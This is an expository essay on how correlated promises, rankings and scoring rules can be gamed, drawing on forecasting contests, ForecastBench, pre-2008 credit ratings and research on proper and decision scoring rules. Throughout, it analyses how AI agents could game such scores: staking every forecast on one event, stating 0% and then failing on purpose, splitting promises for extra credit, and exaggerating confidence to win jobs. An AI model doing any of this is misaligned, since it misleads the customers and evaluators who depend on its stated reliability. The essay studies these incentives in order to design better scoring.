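A ranking acts as a high threshold that depends on the competitors' scores. Suppose 11 agents each make 20 promises, and each promise has a 60% chance of being kept. If all the promises are independent, each agent has a 1 in 11 chance of finishing first, with ties split evenly. If one agent instead makes all its promises depend on a single event, it has a 60% chance of keeping all 20. It finishes first about that often, because its rivals almost never keep all of theirs.

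The customer may end up with a worse agent. Suppose 90 agents make independent promises and keep 70% of them on average. Another ten keep only 50% on average, but each of these makes all its promises depend on a single event, and the ten events are unrelated. The chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is 99.9%, while the chance that any of the other 90 has one is about 7%. A customer who hires the top-ranked agent will nearly always get one that is less reliable than most of those ranked below it.

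### Distorted forecasts

Forecasting contests are the closest evidence on this kind of competition. Contestants usually state probabilities and are graded with a proper score, so honesty maximizes their expected score, but a prize for the top few places can still reward dishonesty. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, measured this incentive by simulating a five-question contest between one contestant who knew the true probabilities and 30 who were less accurate. Each question asked for a number, and contestants had to state a mean and a spread for it.

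The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it answered honestly. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting the spread in two answers raised it to 17.3%. These are the best results from a search through many distortions, so they may slightly overstate the gain. With about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

A second simulation used ten yes-or-no questions and 35 contestants. Five skilled forecasters each changed their answer to the question they considered closest to 50%, choosing 0% or 100% at random. Across 10,000 contests, these forecasters were the most likely to reach the top five. Honest forecasters of the same skill were the least likely, behind even a group of unskilled forecasters who sometimes got lucky.

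An honest answer of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. An answer of 0% or 100% scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Gambling this way on one of ten questions improves the contestant's average score by 0.025 half the time and worsens it by 0.075 the other half. The expected score is worse, but the gamble can still help a contestant who needs to be among the top few, because they lose little by finishing 30th instead of 12th.

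The advantage sometimes persisted in longer contests. In a simulation with 100 contestants and 30 questions, forecasters who shifted their answers slightly from the true average reached the top five about 15% of the time, compared with about 10% for the perfect forecaster. Sempere and Lawsen explain this as a trade-off between the mean and the variance of the score. The size of these effects depends on the mix of contestants they chose, and the simulations don't show how many real forecasters behave this way.

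*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he structured his answers to "maximize my probability of winning". He also avoided answers that many competitors were likely to give, since a correct forecast that everyone shares doesn't move anyone up the ranking.

The reward for forecasting well can be reputation instead of a prize. When Sempere and Lawsen were writing their paper, the company Good Judgment drew its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of forecasters on its public site, provided they had made over 100 predictions. That title can help a career, so a forecaster just below the cut-off has a reason to take risks.

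Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing fixed prizes with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. An evaluator could similarly make an agent's chance of being hired proportional to the number of promises it has kept. The agent with 20 promises would then expect 12 tickets whether or not the promises were correlated. The reward has to rise steeply enough to make effort worthwhile, but if it rises too steeply, the incentive to gamble returns. A lottery also doesn't stop agents from entering many contests and publicising only the ones they win.

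### Betting everything on one event

The simulated contestants had to distort their answers because the questions were independent. When many questions depend on one event, a forecaster can take a much larger gamble by assuming a particular outcome for that event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an AI system forecasting, in September 2024, American politics and economics in 2025. An honest system would estimate each probability under a Republican and a Democratic presidential victory, then average the two, weighted by each party's chance of winning. To top the ranking, the system should instead pick a winner and answer every question as if that party had already won.

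In their simple model, someone secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, a second coin will land heads two thirds of the time, and if it lands tails, the second coin will land heads one third of the time. Three forecasters then predict a series of flips of the second coin. One always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and the honest forecaster says 1/2, which is the correct probability for anyone who doesn't know how the secret flip landed. The table gives their average log score penalties in bits, where lower is better.

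| Forecast for each flip | Secret coin lands heads | Secret coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| 1/3 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but comes second in both cases. It can win only when the flips split unusually evenly between heads and tails. In a contest with 20 flips, it needs 9, 10 or 11 heads, which happens 18% of the time. With 100 flips, it wins about 4% of the time.

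When questions share a cause, adding more of them strengthens the incentive to distort, whereas in Sempere and Lawsen's five-question simulations it weakened that incentive. Independent luck averages out over a long contest, but a shared cause affects every question in the same way, so a longer contest makes it more certain that whoever guessed the cause correctly will win. Similarly, an agent that stakes 100 promises on one event is as likely to end with a perfect record as one that stakes 20.

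Paleka and colleagues describe a winner's curse. If people test many AI forecasters with different biases and pick the best performer, they will tend to choose one whose overconfidence happened to suit that year's events, and its later results will disappoint them. A system that is simply overconfident about an election gets the same advantage as one that deliberately gambles on it.

Paleka and colleagues found no clear evidence that AI forecasters behave this way. They were uncertain partly because models at the time gave inconsistent answers to related questions, and a model can bet everything on one outcome only if it applies the same assumption across those questions. No later study appears to have tested this directly.

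### How ForecastBench treats dependent questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public ranking of AI and human forecasters, shows how hard it is to allow for shared causes in practice. It compared 17 language models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who had done very well in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters beat the best model, and chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 0.1% of the time. But the statistical test treated every question as independent, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge could make the result look more certain than it was. They were "somewhat reassured" because their questions came from many subjects and sources.

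Variety helps but may not be enough. The comparison used 498 scored forecasts from 200 questions, because a single question, such as one about a temperature or a share price, could produce forecasts for several dates. If the differences between two forecasters' scores had an average correlation of only 0.01 across forecasts, the effective-number formula implies that these 498 forecasts would be equivalent to 83 independent ones. One of the benchmark's standard questions is whether a named company's share price will rise by a given date, and a general fall in the market would decide the answer for many companies at once.

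The benchmark tested whether models could handle dependence themselves. Half of the 1,000 questions for AI systems joined two ordinary questions and asked for the probability of each combination of outcomes, such as the stock market reaching a record high while the economy enters a recession. The models did badly on them. The human forecasters were not asked these questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate forecasts as if the events were independent. Even with this handicap, the superforecasters did better on the set that included such pairs, with a Brier score of 0.076 compared with 0.130 for the best model.

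The ranking has since changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a score that adjusts for difficulty, so that forecasters who answered different questions can share one ranking. For questions from prediction markets, it measures difficulty by the error of the market's forecast. The institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduces the Brier Index, which puts the result on a more readable scale. Neither change corrects for dependence between questions.

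The difficulty adjustment removes one kind of shared luck. If a surprise makes many questions hard for everyone, the market does badly too, so subtracting its error keeps the surprise from hurting the other forecasters' scores. The adjustment doesn't help against a forecaster who bets on the surprise. Suppose ten questions all depend on one election and the market puts each at 50%. A forecaster who assumes one party will win answers 90% or 10% on each question. The forecaster's Brier score on each question is 0.24 better than the market's if that party wins and 0.56 worse if it loses.

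That could easily decide a comparison. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the superforecasters' entry in August 2026 was still based on forecasts made on one day in July 2024. They beat the market by an average of 0.017 on the 57 market questions that had resolved. Ten successful election bets among 57 questions would improve a forecaster's average by 0.042, more than twice that margin. The AI entries came from 33 rounds on different dates, which spreads the risk for systems that took part in many rounds.

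In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. Dominus tested whether anyone beat the market. He resampled each forecaster's questions 2,000 times, again treating the questions as independent. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after he corrected for multiple tests. Correlation between questions would make the true uncertainty larger, which weakens the finding that 442 entries did worse but strengthens the finding that none did better.

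Dominus also found that several anonymous entries among the top 30 gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price on 40% to 67% of questions. A system that bet everything on one event would have to depart from the market on many questions at once, so at least some leading systems seem to be doing something closer to the opposite. But Dominus was looking for copying, and he could have missed a few shared bets among the remaining forecasts.

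### Turning risky loans into safe claims

Correlation helps contestants in forecasting contests because the threshold for winning is high. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks made large profits from low thresholds, and they underestimated the danger of correlation. A loan is a promise to pay, a default is a broken promise, and a credit rating serves as a reputation. Banks pooled thousands of risky loans and sold claims on the payments, and many of these claims received the highest possible rating.

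*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) explains the method with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim takes the first loss, so it pays only if both bonds pay. The senior claim pays if at least one bond pays. If the bonds are independent, the senior claim fails only 1% of the time, so the bank has made a fairly safe investment out of two risky ones.

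The result depends on the correlation between the bonds. Both default with chance 0.01 + 0.09·r, by the formula for correlated promises.

| Correlation | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The senior claim pays if at least one of the two payments arrives, and correlation makes it riskier. The junior claim pays only if both arrive, and correlation makes it safer. The expected total payment is $1.80 in every row, so correlation only moves risk from the junior investor to the senior one.

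Larger pools produce more safe claims. With three independent bonds, the three claims fail 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1% of the time, so two of the three are safer than any of the bonds. A bank can also pool the 19% junior claims from two separate pairs of bonds and rank new claims on them. The new senior claim fails only when both junior claims fail, which happens 3.6% of the time.

Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half the value of a bond that defaulted. The correlation was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. The senior claim made up 88% of each pool and lost money only if the pool lost more than 12% of its value, so it was safe if at least 76 of the 100 borrowers paid. On average, 95 would pay. The bonds themselves would have been rated BB+, just below the grade that cautious investors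 accept, but the senior claim was rated AAA, the top rating.

A contractor could also promise to deliver at least 76 of 100 orders on time, much like the release promise that forgave one missed clause out of ten. If each order independently has a 95% chance of arriving on time, the contractor is almost certain to keep the promise. If all 100 depend on one warehouse that has a 5% chance of closing, the promise is no safer than a promise to deliver a single order on time.

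### Small errors in the estimates

The senior claims looked safe only if the estimates behind them were very accurate. Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* gives an example, credited to a book by Robert Pozen. A bank pools 100 independent mortgages, each of which pays $1 or nothing and has a 5% chance of default. It sells 100 ranked claims on the pool. The first fails if any borrower defaults, and the tenth fails if ten or more do. The bank then collects the tenth claims from 100 such pools and ranks new claims on them in the same way. The table shows what happens if the true chance of default is 6%.

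| | At 5% default risk | At 6% default risk |
|---|---|---|
| One mortgage | 5% | 6% |
| Tenth claim on the mortgages | 2.8% | 7.75% |
| Tenth claim on the re-pooled claims | 0.05% | 24.7% |

An error of one percentage point nearly triples the risk of the tenth claim. It multiplies the risk of the re-pooled claim by about 450, because the bank uses the incorrect result of the first calculation in the second.

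An error about correlation can do as much harm even when the average default rate is correct. Suppose four years in five are good, with a 3% default risk, and one is bad, with a 13% risk. The average is still 5%, and the correlation between two mortgages is only about 0.03. But ten or more borrowers default in 85% of bad years, so the tenth claim fails 17% of the time instead of 2.8%. If bad years hit every pool at once, the re-pooled claim fails in almost all of them, or about 20% of the time, while its buyers expected 0.05%.

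Coval and colleagues' simulation shows the same fragility, measured in ratings. The middle claim in the table absorbs losses between 6% and 12% of the pool's value. BBB− is the lowest rating that cautious investors accept. The simulation changes one estimate at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Claim | Original estimates | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 | Default risk 7.5% | Default risk 10% |
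|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, single pool | BBB− | BB− | B+ | B+ | CCC |
| Senior, single pool | AAA | A+ | BBB− | AAA | A+ |
| Middle, re-pooled | AAA | B+ | C | BBB− | Below the scale |
| Senior, re-pooled | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

Part of this fragility comes from the rating scale. In historical data from the rating agency Fitch, 0.19% of AAA bonds and 7.26% of BBB− bonds default within ten years, with eight grades in between. A senior claim can therefore drop several grades while its expected payment barely changes. When the default risk in the simulation doubled from 5% to 10%, the senior claim on a single pool lost only 0.01% of its expected value, while the re-pooled middle claim, which had also started at AAA, lost half.

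### What happened to the ratings

By the middle of the 2000s, the agencies were rating about 60% of pooled-debt products worldwide AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. The share of these products, usually called collateralized debt obligations, that were backed by claims on other pools rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Many of the original loans were mortgages to people with poor credit, often made in the same areas at around the same time, so a fall in house prices would affect them all.

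In 2007, after house prices fell and defaults rose, the rating agency Moody's downgraded 31% of the claims on pools of mortgages and other consumer debt that it had rated, including 14% of those it had first rated AAA. Of 30 such claims that the bank Merrill Lynch had sold with AAA ratings that year, 27 fell to "junk". An index of 20 mortgage securities from early 2007, all originally rated BBB, fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

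Even without errors, the ratings also had the weakness that they measured how likely a claim was to fail but not when. An ordinary company may go bankrupt at any time because of its own mistakes, whereas a senior claim on a large pool fails mainly when the whole economy does badly and its owner is losing money elsewhere too. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should have demanded much higher returns for this risk. A promise score has the same gap, since it doesn't distinguish an agent that fails occasionally from one that fails only when every other supplier fails too.

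### Bad estimates and bad incentives

Some of the agencies' mistakes were honest, or at least careless rather than deliberate. There was little history of mortgage lending to people with poor credit, so nobody could estimate well how correlated their defaults would be. Moody's admitted in 2008 that it had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars' worth of products because of a programming error. In March 2007, an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen to its ratings if house prices fell by 1% or 2% over an extended period. Fitch replied that its models "would break down completely", because they relied on prices continuing to rise, as they had for 50 years.

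But the agencies had a motive to be lenient. The banks that created the claims paid for the ratings, and by 2006 such products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue. Bank regulations made the top grade especially valuable, because a bank needed only half as much capital to hold AAA securities as to hold others of investment grade. In an internal email, one analyst complained that a model missed half of a deal's risk and wrote that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

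Honest mistakes are hard to tell from convenient ones. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found a way to compare them within one agency. A ratings team, which dealt with the banks, assessed each product when it went on sale. A surveillance team, which did not, reassessed it soon afterwards with the same model. Griffin and Tang compared the two teams' reports on 355 products for which both reports appeared within 180 days.

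Both teams reported the variability of a pool's losses as a multiple of what it would be if the loans were independent. This multiple averaged 1.78 for the ratings team and was 0.116 higher for the surveillance team. Dividing the number of loans in a pool by the square of the multiple gives the effective number of loans. A pool of 100 equal loans is therefore equivalent to about 32 independent loans by the ratings team's estimate and about 28 by the surveillance team's. The surveillance team also judged the loans to be at least one grade worse in 37% of products and at least one grade better in 10%.

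The surveillance team was closer to the truth. AAA claims later had larger downgrades where the team had raised the correlation most. Griffin and Tang found the gap between the teams even in pools that were complete when they went on sale, and before the mortgage market collapsed, so new information doesn't easily explain it. By the surveillance team's figures, 19.7% of products had at least one AAA claim that failed the agency's own test for that rating, yet the agency had not downgraded them.

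This is good evidence that the team with a commercial interest made more favourable assumptions, though it comes from a single agency and doesn't show what individual analysts intended. It also suggests that incentives explain only part of the failure, because about 80% of the products still passed the AAA test on the surveillance team's figures. Much of the error probably lay in assumptions that both teams shared.

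The agencies also departed from their models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 products and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA share than its main model supported. It made the largest adjustments where the model supported the smallest AAA share, and those products were later downgraded the most. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* points to competition as one reason. Moody's and S&P often disagreed about default correlations yet usually gave AAA to the same share of a product, and each adjusted its result upwards when the other's assumptions were more lenient.

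To avoid the honest error, an evaluator needs to allow for uncertainty in its estimates. Coval and colleagues recommend averaging over a range of plausible default rates and correlations instead of using a single best guess. This would leave far fewer claims rated AAA. An evaluator could still choose a convenient range, so the second problem needs a different remedy, such as a check by someone who gains nothing from the rating.

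### Where pooled debt differs from promise scores

Credit ratings are forecasts, and the agencies went wrong by underestimating the chance that many borrowers would default together. An additive promise score is mainly a record of what has happened and doesn't estimate the chance that promises will fail together. The same error appears only when someone reads the score as a forecast, or when the evaluator sets a benchmark chance for a promise such as "at least 76 of 100 orders".

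The homeowners who made the promises also didn't choose which pool their mortgage went into, and they gained nothing from its rating. The bank chose the loans, set the bars and sold the claims. In a promise score, one agent can do all of this, and it also influences whether the promises are kept. It therefore has more room than the banks had to arrange correlations to suit a bar, but it can also reduce the risk of breaking them by, for example, lining up a second supplier.

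Investors' losses grew with the number of defaults, and market prices eventually showed that the ratings were wrong. A promise that sets a pass mark is usually scored only as kept or broken, and nobody trades claims on it, so a misjudged correlation may go unnoticed until many promises fail together. Most evaluators of promises aren't paid by the agents they score, so they avoid the rating agencies' most obvious conflict of interest. A marketplace that earns a fee on every job its agents win has a milder version of that conflict.

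## Promises that state their own probability

Like the rating agencies, an evaluator who sets benchmark chances has to estimate risks with little evidence, and must do so for every promise. The agent usually knows more about its own work, so the evaluator could ask the agent for the probability. Instead of "I will copy the data by Friday", the agent promises "I will copy the data by Friday, with probability 0.8", and the evaluator scores that probability with the Brier or log rule.

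The number also helps the promisee, because a company that is told 0.8 can decide whether to pay for a backup. It also lets an agent take on an ambitious job without pretending to be sure of success. But this works only if the agent does best by stating the probability it believes.

### Why honesty pays

Suppose an agent believes it will keep a promise with probability q and states probability p. Let x be 1 if it keeps the promise and 0 if it doesn't. A penalty equal to the absolute gap between p and x rewards exaggeration. If q is 0.7, an agent that honestly states 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while an agent that claims certainty expects only 0.3.

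Glenn Brier proposed squaring the gap in 1950. He wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The expected Brier loss is

q·(1 − p)² + (1 − q)·p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent's stated probability doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is zero only when p = q, so the agent does best by stating its probability honestly.

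Under the log score, the agent loses log₂(1/p) bits if it keeps the promise and log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits if it breaks it. Its expected loss is

q·log₂(1/p) + (1 − q)·log₂(1/(1 − p))

The slope of this function as p changes is

(p − q) / [p(1 − p)·ln 2]

which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The loss is therefore smallest at p = q. An agent that believes 0.7 and states 0.9 adds 0.04 to its expected Brier loss, or 0.22 bits to its expected log loss.

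The forecasting site Metaculus uses the log score, and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Both proofs assume that the agent cares only about its score and can't affect the outcome, which is reasonable for a weather forecaster but often false for someone making a promise.

### One promise or two

The Brier score can rank even honest agents differently depending on how the evaluator divides the work. Suppose two agents each attempt the first two steps of the software migration. Each states its chance of copying the data, and then its chance of switching the staff over once the data is copied. Both agents complete both steps.

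| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of copying the data | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Stated chance of then switching the staff | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Implied chance of doing both | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Brier loss, two promises added up | 0.290 | 0.281 |
| Brier loss, one promise to do both | 0.360 | 0.365 |
| Log loss, two promises added up | 1.32 bits | 1.34 bits |
| Log loss, one promise to do both | 1.32 bits | 1.34 bits |

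Agent 2 has the better Brier score when the evaluator scores the two promises separately, but agent 1 has the better one on the joint promise. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which penalises large gaps heavily, so agent 1's 0.50 hurts its score most when the evaluator scores that step alone. Agent 1 has the better log score in both cases.

Smith and Bickel (2020), in *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces*, prove that this is a general problem. Under some common rules, the ranking of forecasters depends on whether the evaluator adds up separate scores or scores the joint distribution, meaning the probabilities of every combination of outcomes. They call a rule strongly additive if the joint score always equals the sum of the scores for the separate and conditional chances, and show that among strictly proper rules only the log score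 qualifies. It does so because

log₂[1/P(A and B)] = log₂[1/P(A)] + log₂[1/P(B given A)]

This is the same property that made the logarithmic difficulty weight neutral towards splitting.

With the Brier score, even two ways of scoring events piece by piece can give different results. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives an example in which forecasters treat rain in New York and rain in Tokyo as independent, and it rains in both cities. An evaluator could score each city separately, or first score the chance that the two cities have the same weather and then the chance of rain in New York given that they do. The evaluator could also score all four combinations at once. The table adds the log losses to McCutcheon's example.

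| Stated chances (New York, Tokyo) | Brier, city by city | Brier, "same weather", then New York | Brier, four combinations | Log loss, any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 2.00 bits |
| 1/3, 4/5 | 0.484 | 0.471 | 0.844 | 1.91 bits |
| 1/2, 0.52 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.730 | 1.94 bits |

The second forecaster ranks first, second or last on the Brier score, depending on the method. An agent that could choose how to divide its promises after seeing the results would pick the division that gave it the best rank.

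McCutcheon also objects that a Brier score for several possible outcomes can penalise an agent for claims that nobody tested. Suppose two agents both state a 0.8 chance of copying the data, and both fail. The first had also stated a 0.5 chance of switching the staff if the copying succeeded, and the second had stated 0.9. If the evaluator applies the Brier score to the three possible results (neither step, the first only, or both), the first agent loses 0.96 and the second 1.16, although neither reached the second step. Under the log score, both lose 2.32 bits.

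### What additivity leaves open

The log score adds up correctly only if each probability after the first is conditional on the outcomes of the earlier steps. If an agent states its chance of completing each migration step as estimated at the start, the score counts the early steps more than once, as it did with difficulty weights, and overstates the agent's losses. The log score also can't show whether an agent understands how its promises are connected. An agent that states 10% for each of ten promises gets the same total whether it knows they all depend on one server or thinks they are independent.

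An agent can still easily improve its average score by adding near-certain promises. If it makes ten promises at an honest 50%, its average Brier loss is 0.25 and its average log loss is 1 bit. If it adds ninety promises at an honest 99%, its expected averages fall to 0.034 and 0.17 bits. Summing the losses instead of averaging them prevents this but creates a worse problem, because an agent can then get a perfect score by promising nothing.

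An evaluator could give agents a reason to make promises by awarding a fixed number of points for each forecast and subtracting its log loss. With an award of 4 points per forecast, agent 1 earns 2.68 points for one promise to complete both steps and 6.68 for two separate promises. The total log loss is the same in both cases, but the agent receives the fixed award twice when it makes two promises.

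Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, found a similar effect with completion times. In their model a worker helps forecast how long a task will take and then does the work. They used a family of quadratic scores that reward accurate forecasts and fast work. They proved that if the score can never be negative, the worker always gains by splitting a task with two independent parts and forecasting each part separately. They considered this a drawback, because the worker learns nothing about one part by finishing the other.

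If scores can be negative, one combined forecast can instead earn more than separate ones. Under one such rule, a single forecast for two independent steps that take an average of three days each earns 18 points more than two forecasts. A fixed bonus of more than 18 points per forecast makes splitting worthwhile again. With a smaller bonus, the worker splits only if the two times are correlated strongly enough that finishing the first step helps it forecast the second. Splitting then gives the company better information, which may justify the extra points.

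### Promising to fail

An agent that states a 0% chance of doing something and then doesn't do it gets a perfect score. Its Brier loss and log loss are both zero, the same as for an agent that promised with certainty and delivered. Weather forecasters can't exploit this because they don't control the weather, but an agent can guarantee its own failure by doing nothing. If it expects to keep a promise 60% of the time by working hard, and states that probability, its expected loss is 0.24 under the Brier score or 0.97 bits under the log score. Stating 0% and doing nothing reduces either loss to zero.

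The problem continues after the agent has stated its probability. Suppose it said 20% and then finds the job easier than expected. Under the Brier score, it now faces a penalty of 0.64 for keeping the promise and only 0.04 for breaking it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give the example of a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully, which may encourage employees to sabotage the launch. They identify every proper scoring rule that doesn't encourage harmful actions, and show that using such rules requires overpayment.

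An employee can also manipulate a forecast of how long a job will take by working slowly enough to match it. Since 2009, IBM has recorded managers' forecasts and actual completion times for its internal software tasks on "Blue Sheets" and recognised the top scorers. Bacon and colleagues report some evidence of collusion between workers and managers in this data, much of which is self-reported. To prevent this, they require a score that falls whenever the work takes longer, whatever the forecast was. They assume that pay and promotion already encourage effort, so the score only has to avoid weakening those incentives. Payment on delivery similarly gives a promisor a reason to deliver, so a promisee who pays this way may not need to worry about a small reward for failing.

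Sometimes an agent's stated probability affects the outcome. A customer who hears a confident promise may cooperate more, which makes success more likely. Suppose the chance of success is 0.36 plus 0.4 times the stated chance. An agent that states 0.6 is then exactly right, with an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If it exaggerates and states 0.8, the chance of success rises to only 0.68, but its expected loss still falls to 0.232.

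Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that for every strictly proper score, there are situations where a prediction affects its own outcome and the report with the best expected score is inaccurate. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best report is almost never the accurate one. For yes-or-no outcomes, they can design scores that bring the best report as close to accuracy as desired, if the stated probability has a limited effect on the outcome. This is impossible with more than two outcomes.

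### Scoring against a benchmark

An evaluator can subtract the agent's loss from the loss of someone who had stated the benchmark chance b. Under the log score, the agent then gains

log₂(p/b) if it keeps the promise, and log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − b)] if it breaks it

The agent still does best by stating the probability it believes, because the number it states doesn't affect the benchmark's loss. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that adding to the score any amount that depends only on the outcome leaves the best forecast unchanged.

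This fixes several of the earlier problems, although the evaluator has to estimate benchmarks again. An agent that states the benchmark chance earns zero, so ninety typical 99% promises no longer improve its score. Promising nothing also earns zero, which is no longer the best possible score. Agents that take on hard promises don't look worse for being uncertain about them.

But an agent can still raise its score by failing on purpose. If the benchmark is 10%, an agent that states 100% and keeps the promise gains 3.32 bits, and one that states 0% and breaks it gains 0.15 bits. If the benchmark is 90%, the two gains are swapped, so an agent gets the most credit for announcing that it will break an easy promise and then breaking it.

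Splitting a promise can also still raise a firm's score. The firm in the earlier example succeeds at copying data 95% of the time, at switching staff 50% of the time and at shutting down the old system 5% of the time. If it honestly states its chance of completing the whole migration, about 2.4%, it expects to gain 0.07 bits. If it instead states its chance for each step when it reaches that step, it expects to gain 0.23 bits. The separate forecasts are more informative, so some extra credit is reasonable, but 0.10 of the 0.23 bits come from correctly predicting that it will do worse than its rivals at the last step.

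### Giving the agent a share in success

The simplest way to discourage deliberate failure is to add a bonus for keeping the promise. Under the Brier score, a bonus of 1 is enough that breaking a promise never scores higher than keeping it, whatever probability the agent stated. No finite bonus is enough under the log score. With a bonus of 4 bits, for example, an agent that stated a probability below 1/17 (about 6%) still scores higher by breaking the promise.

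Halving the Brier score with its bonus gives a convenient rule:

score = p·x − p²/2

This is the yes-or-no case of a rule from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*. They interpret such rules as selling the agent shares in the project. Here the agent buys p shares, each paying 1 if it keeps the promise. The price rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the course of one full share, so the agent buys until the price equals its estimate of the chance of success. An honest agent's expected score is q²/2, so it gains by making success more likely.

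Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. The decision-maker then follows the recommendation. Rewarding the expert for accuracy alone can produce bad advice. Suppose the best action leads to four equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, the expert earns 0.25 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

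They prove that no scoring rule can strictly reward accuracy about every detail of the result without sometimes encouraging the agent to recommend a worse action. A rule that avoids this problem can strictly reward only an honest estimate of the recommended action's expected value to the decision-maker. This limit doesn't matter if the promisee cares only whether the agent keeps the promise, because the expected value is then just the chance of success. It matters more if the evaluator also wants a forecast of the delivery date, because rewarding accuracy about the date could lead the agent to choose a slow, predictable method over a better one.

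Their expert doesn't carry out the action or spend any effort on it. An agent that makes a promise does both, so its share has to be worth more than the effort it saves by neglecting the work. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proposes scoring several agents against each other so that one's gain is another's loss, which removes their incentive to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. This is harder to apply to promises because usually only one agent does the work.

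The share rule on its own rewards padding, since a nearly certain promise earns almost 0.5. The evaluator can prevent this by subtracting b²/2, the amount a typical agent would expect to earn. Because this amount doesn't depend on the outcome, subtracting it doesn't bring back the reward for failure.

| Agent's statement and action | Benchmark 10% | Benchmark 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Log gain: states 100% and keeps the promise | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits |
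| Log gain: states 0% and breaks it | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Share rule less b²/2: states 100% and keeps the promise | 0.495 | 0.095 |
| Share rule less b²/2: states 0% and breaks it | −0.005 | −0.405 |

The adjusted share rule treats both kinds of promise sensibly, but it isn't additive. An agent that is certain of the first two migration steps and completes them earns 0.42 if it promises them together and 0.555 if it promises them separately. A log score with a bonus for each kept promise has the same weakness, because splitting the work earns more bonuses. Bacon and colleagues use a bonus for a different purpose, to offset negative scores, and award it only when the worker finishes the whole task. The same restriction would help here if the evaluator can tell a whole task from part of one.

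### When the stated chance wins the job

An agent may also exaggerate because customers read its promises before deciding whom to hire. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, by Boutilier (2011), notes that standard scoring rules assume the expert cares only about the score, and also accounts for the value the expert places on the resulting decision. Two papers from 2026 consider this kind of conflict for AI agents.

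Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent that knows its exact chance of success and states a probability to get approval for a job. A strictly proper score penalises inaccuracy, but the agent also benefits from approval. The customer wants to approve only agents whose chance is above some minimum, and to approve all of them. They prove that the customer's best approval rule always makes some agents misstate their chances, so the customer cannot have both honest statements and perfect selection.

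The main example uses the Brier score. The customer wants agents with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth as much to an agent as 0.09 points of score. If the customer approved everyone who stated 40%, an agent with a true chance of 20% would claim 40%, because exaggerating would lower its expected score by only 0.2² = 0.04. The customer should instead require 70%. An agent at exactly 40% would then lose 0.3² = 0.09 by exaggerating, which equals the value of approval, so it is indifferent between exaggerating and telling the truth. Agents below 40% state the truth and don't get the job, those between 40% and 70% all claim 70%, and those above 70% state the truth.

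The customer approves exactly the right agents, but anyone who takes the claims literally will overestimate most agents who claim 70%. The customer must also know how much the agents value approval. If it is really worth 0.16, every agent above 30% will claim 70%. If it is worth more than 0.36, an agent at 40% would gain even by claiming certainty, and no fixed cut-off separates the agents correctly.

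A long record makes exaggerating the probability more likely if the evaluator averages scores. In an average over 100 promises, a false statement lowers the agent's score only a hundredth as much as it would with a single promise, while the contract is worth the same. Outcomes can eventually expose the exaggeration, but Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size, so detecting one of 10 percentage points takes on the order of 100 outcomes.

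*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) removes the accuracy score and leaves only reputation. An agent sees whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user doesn't know at first how able or honest the agent is. She either pays a fee to delegate the task or does it herself, and if she does it herself, she doesn't learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

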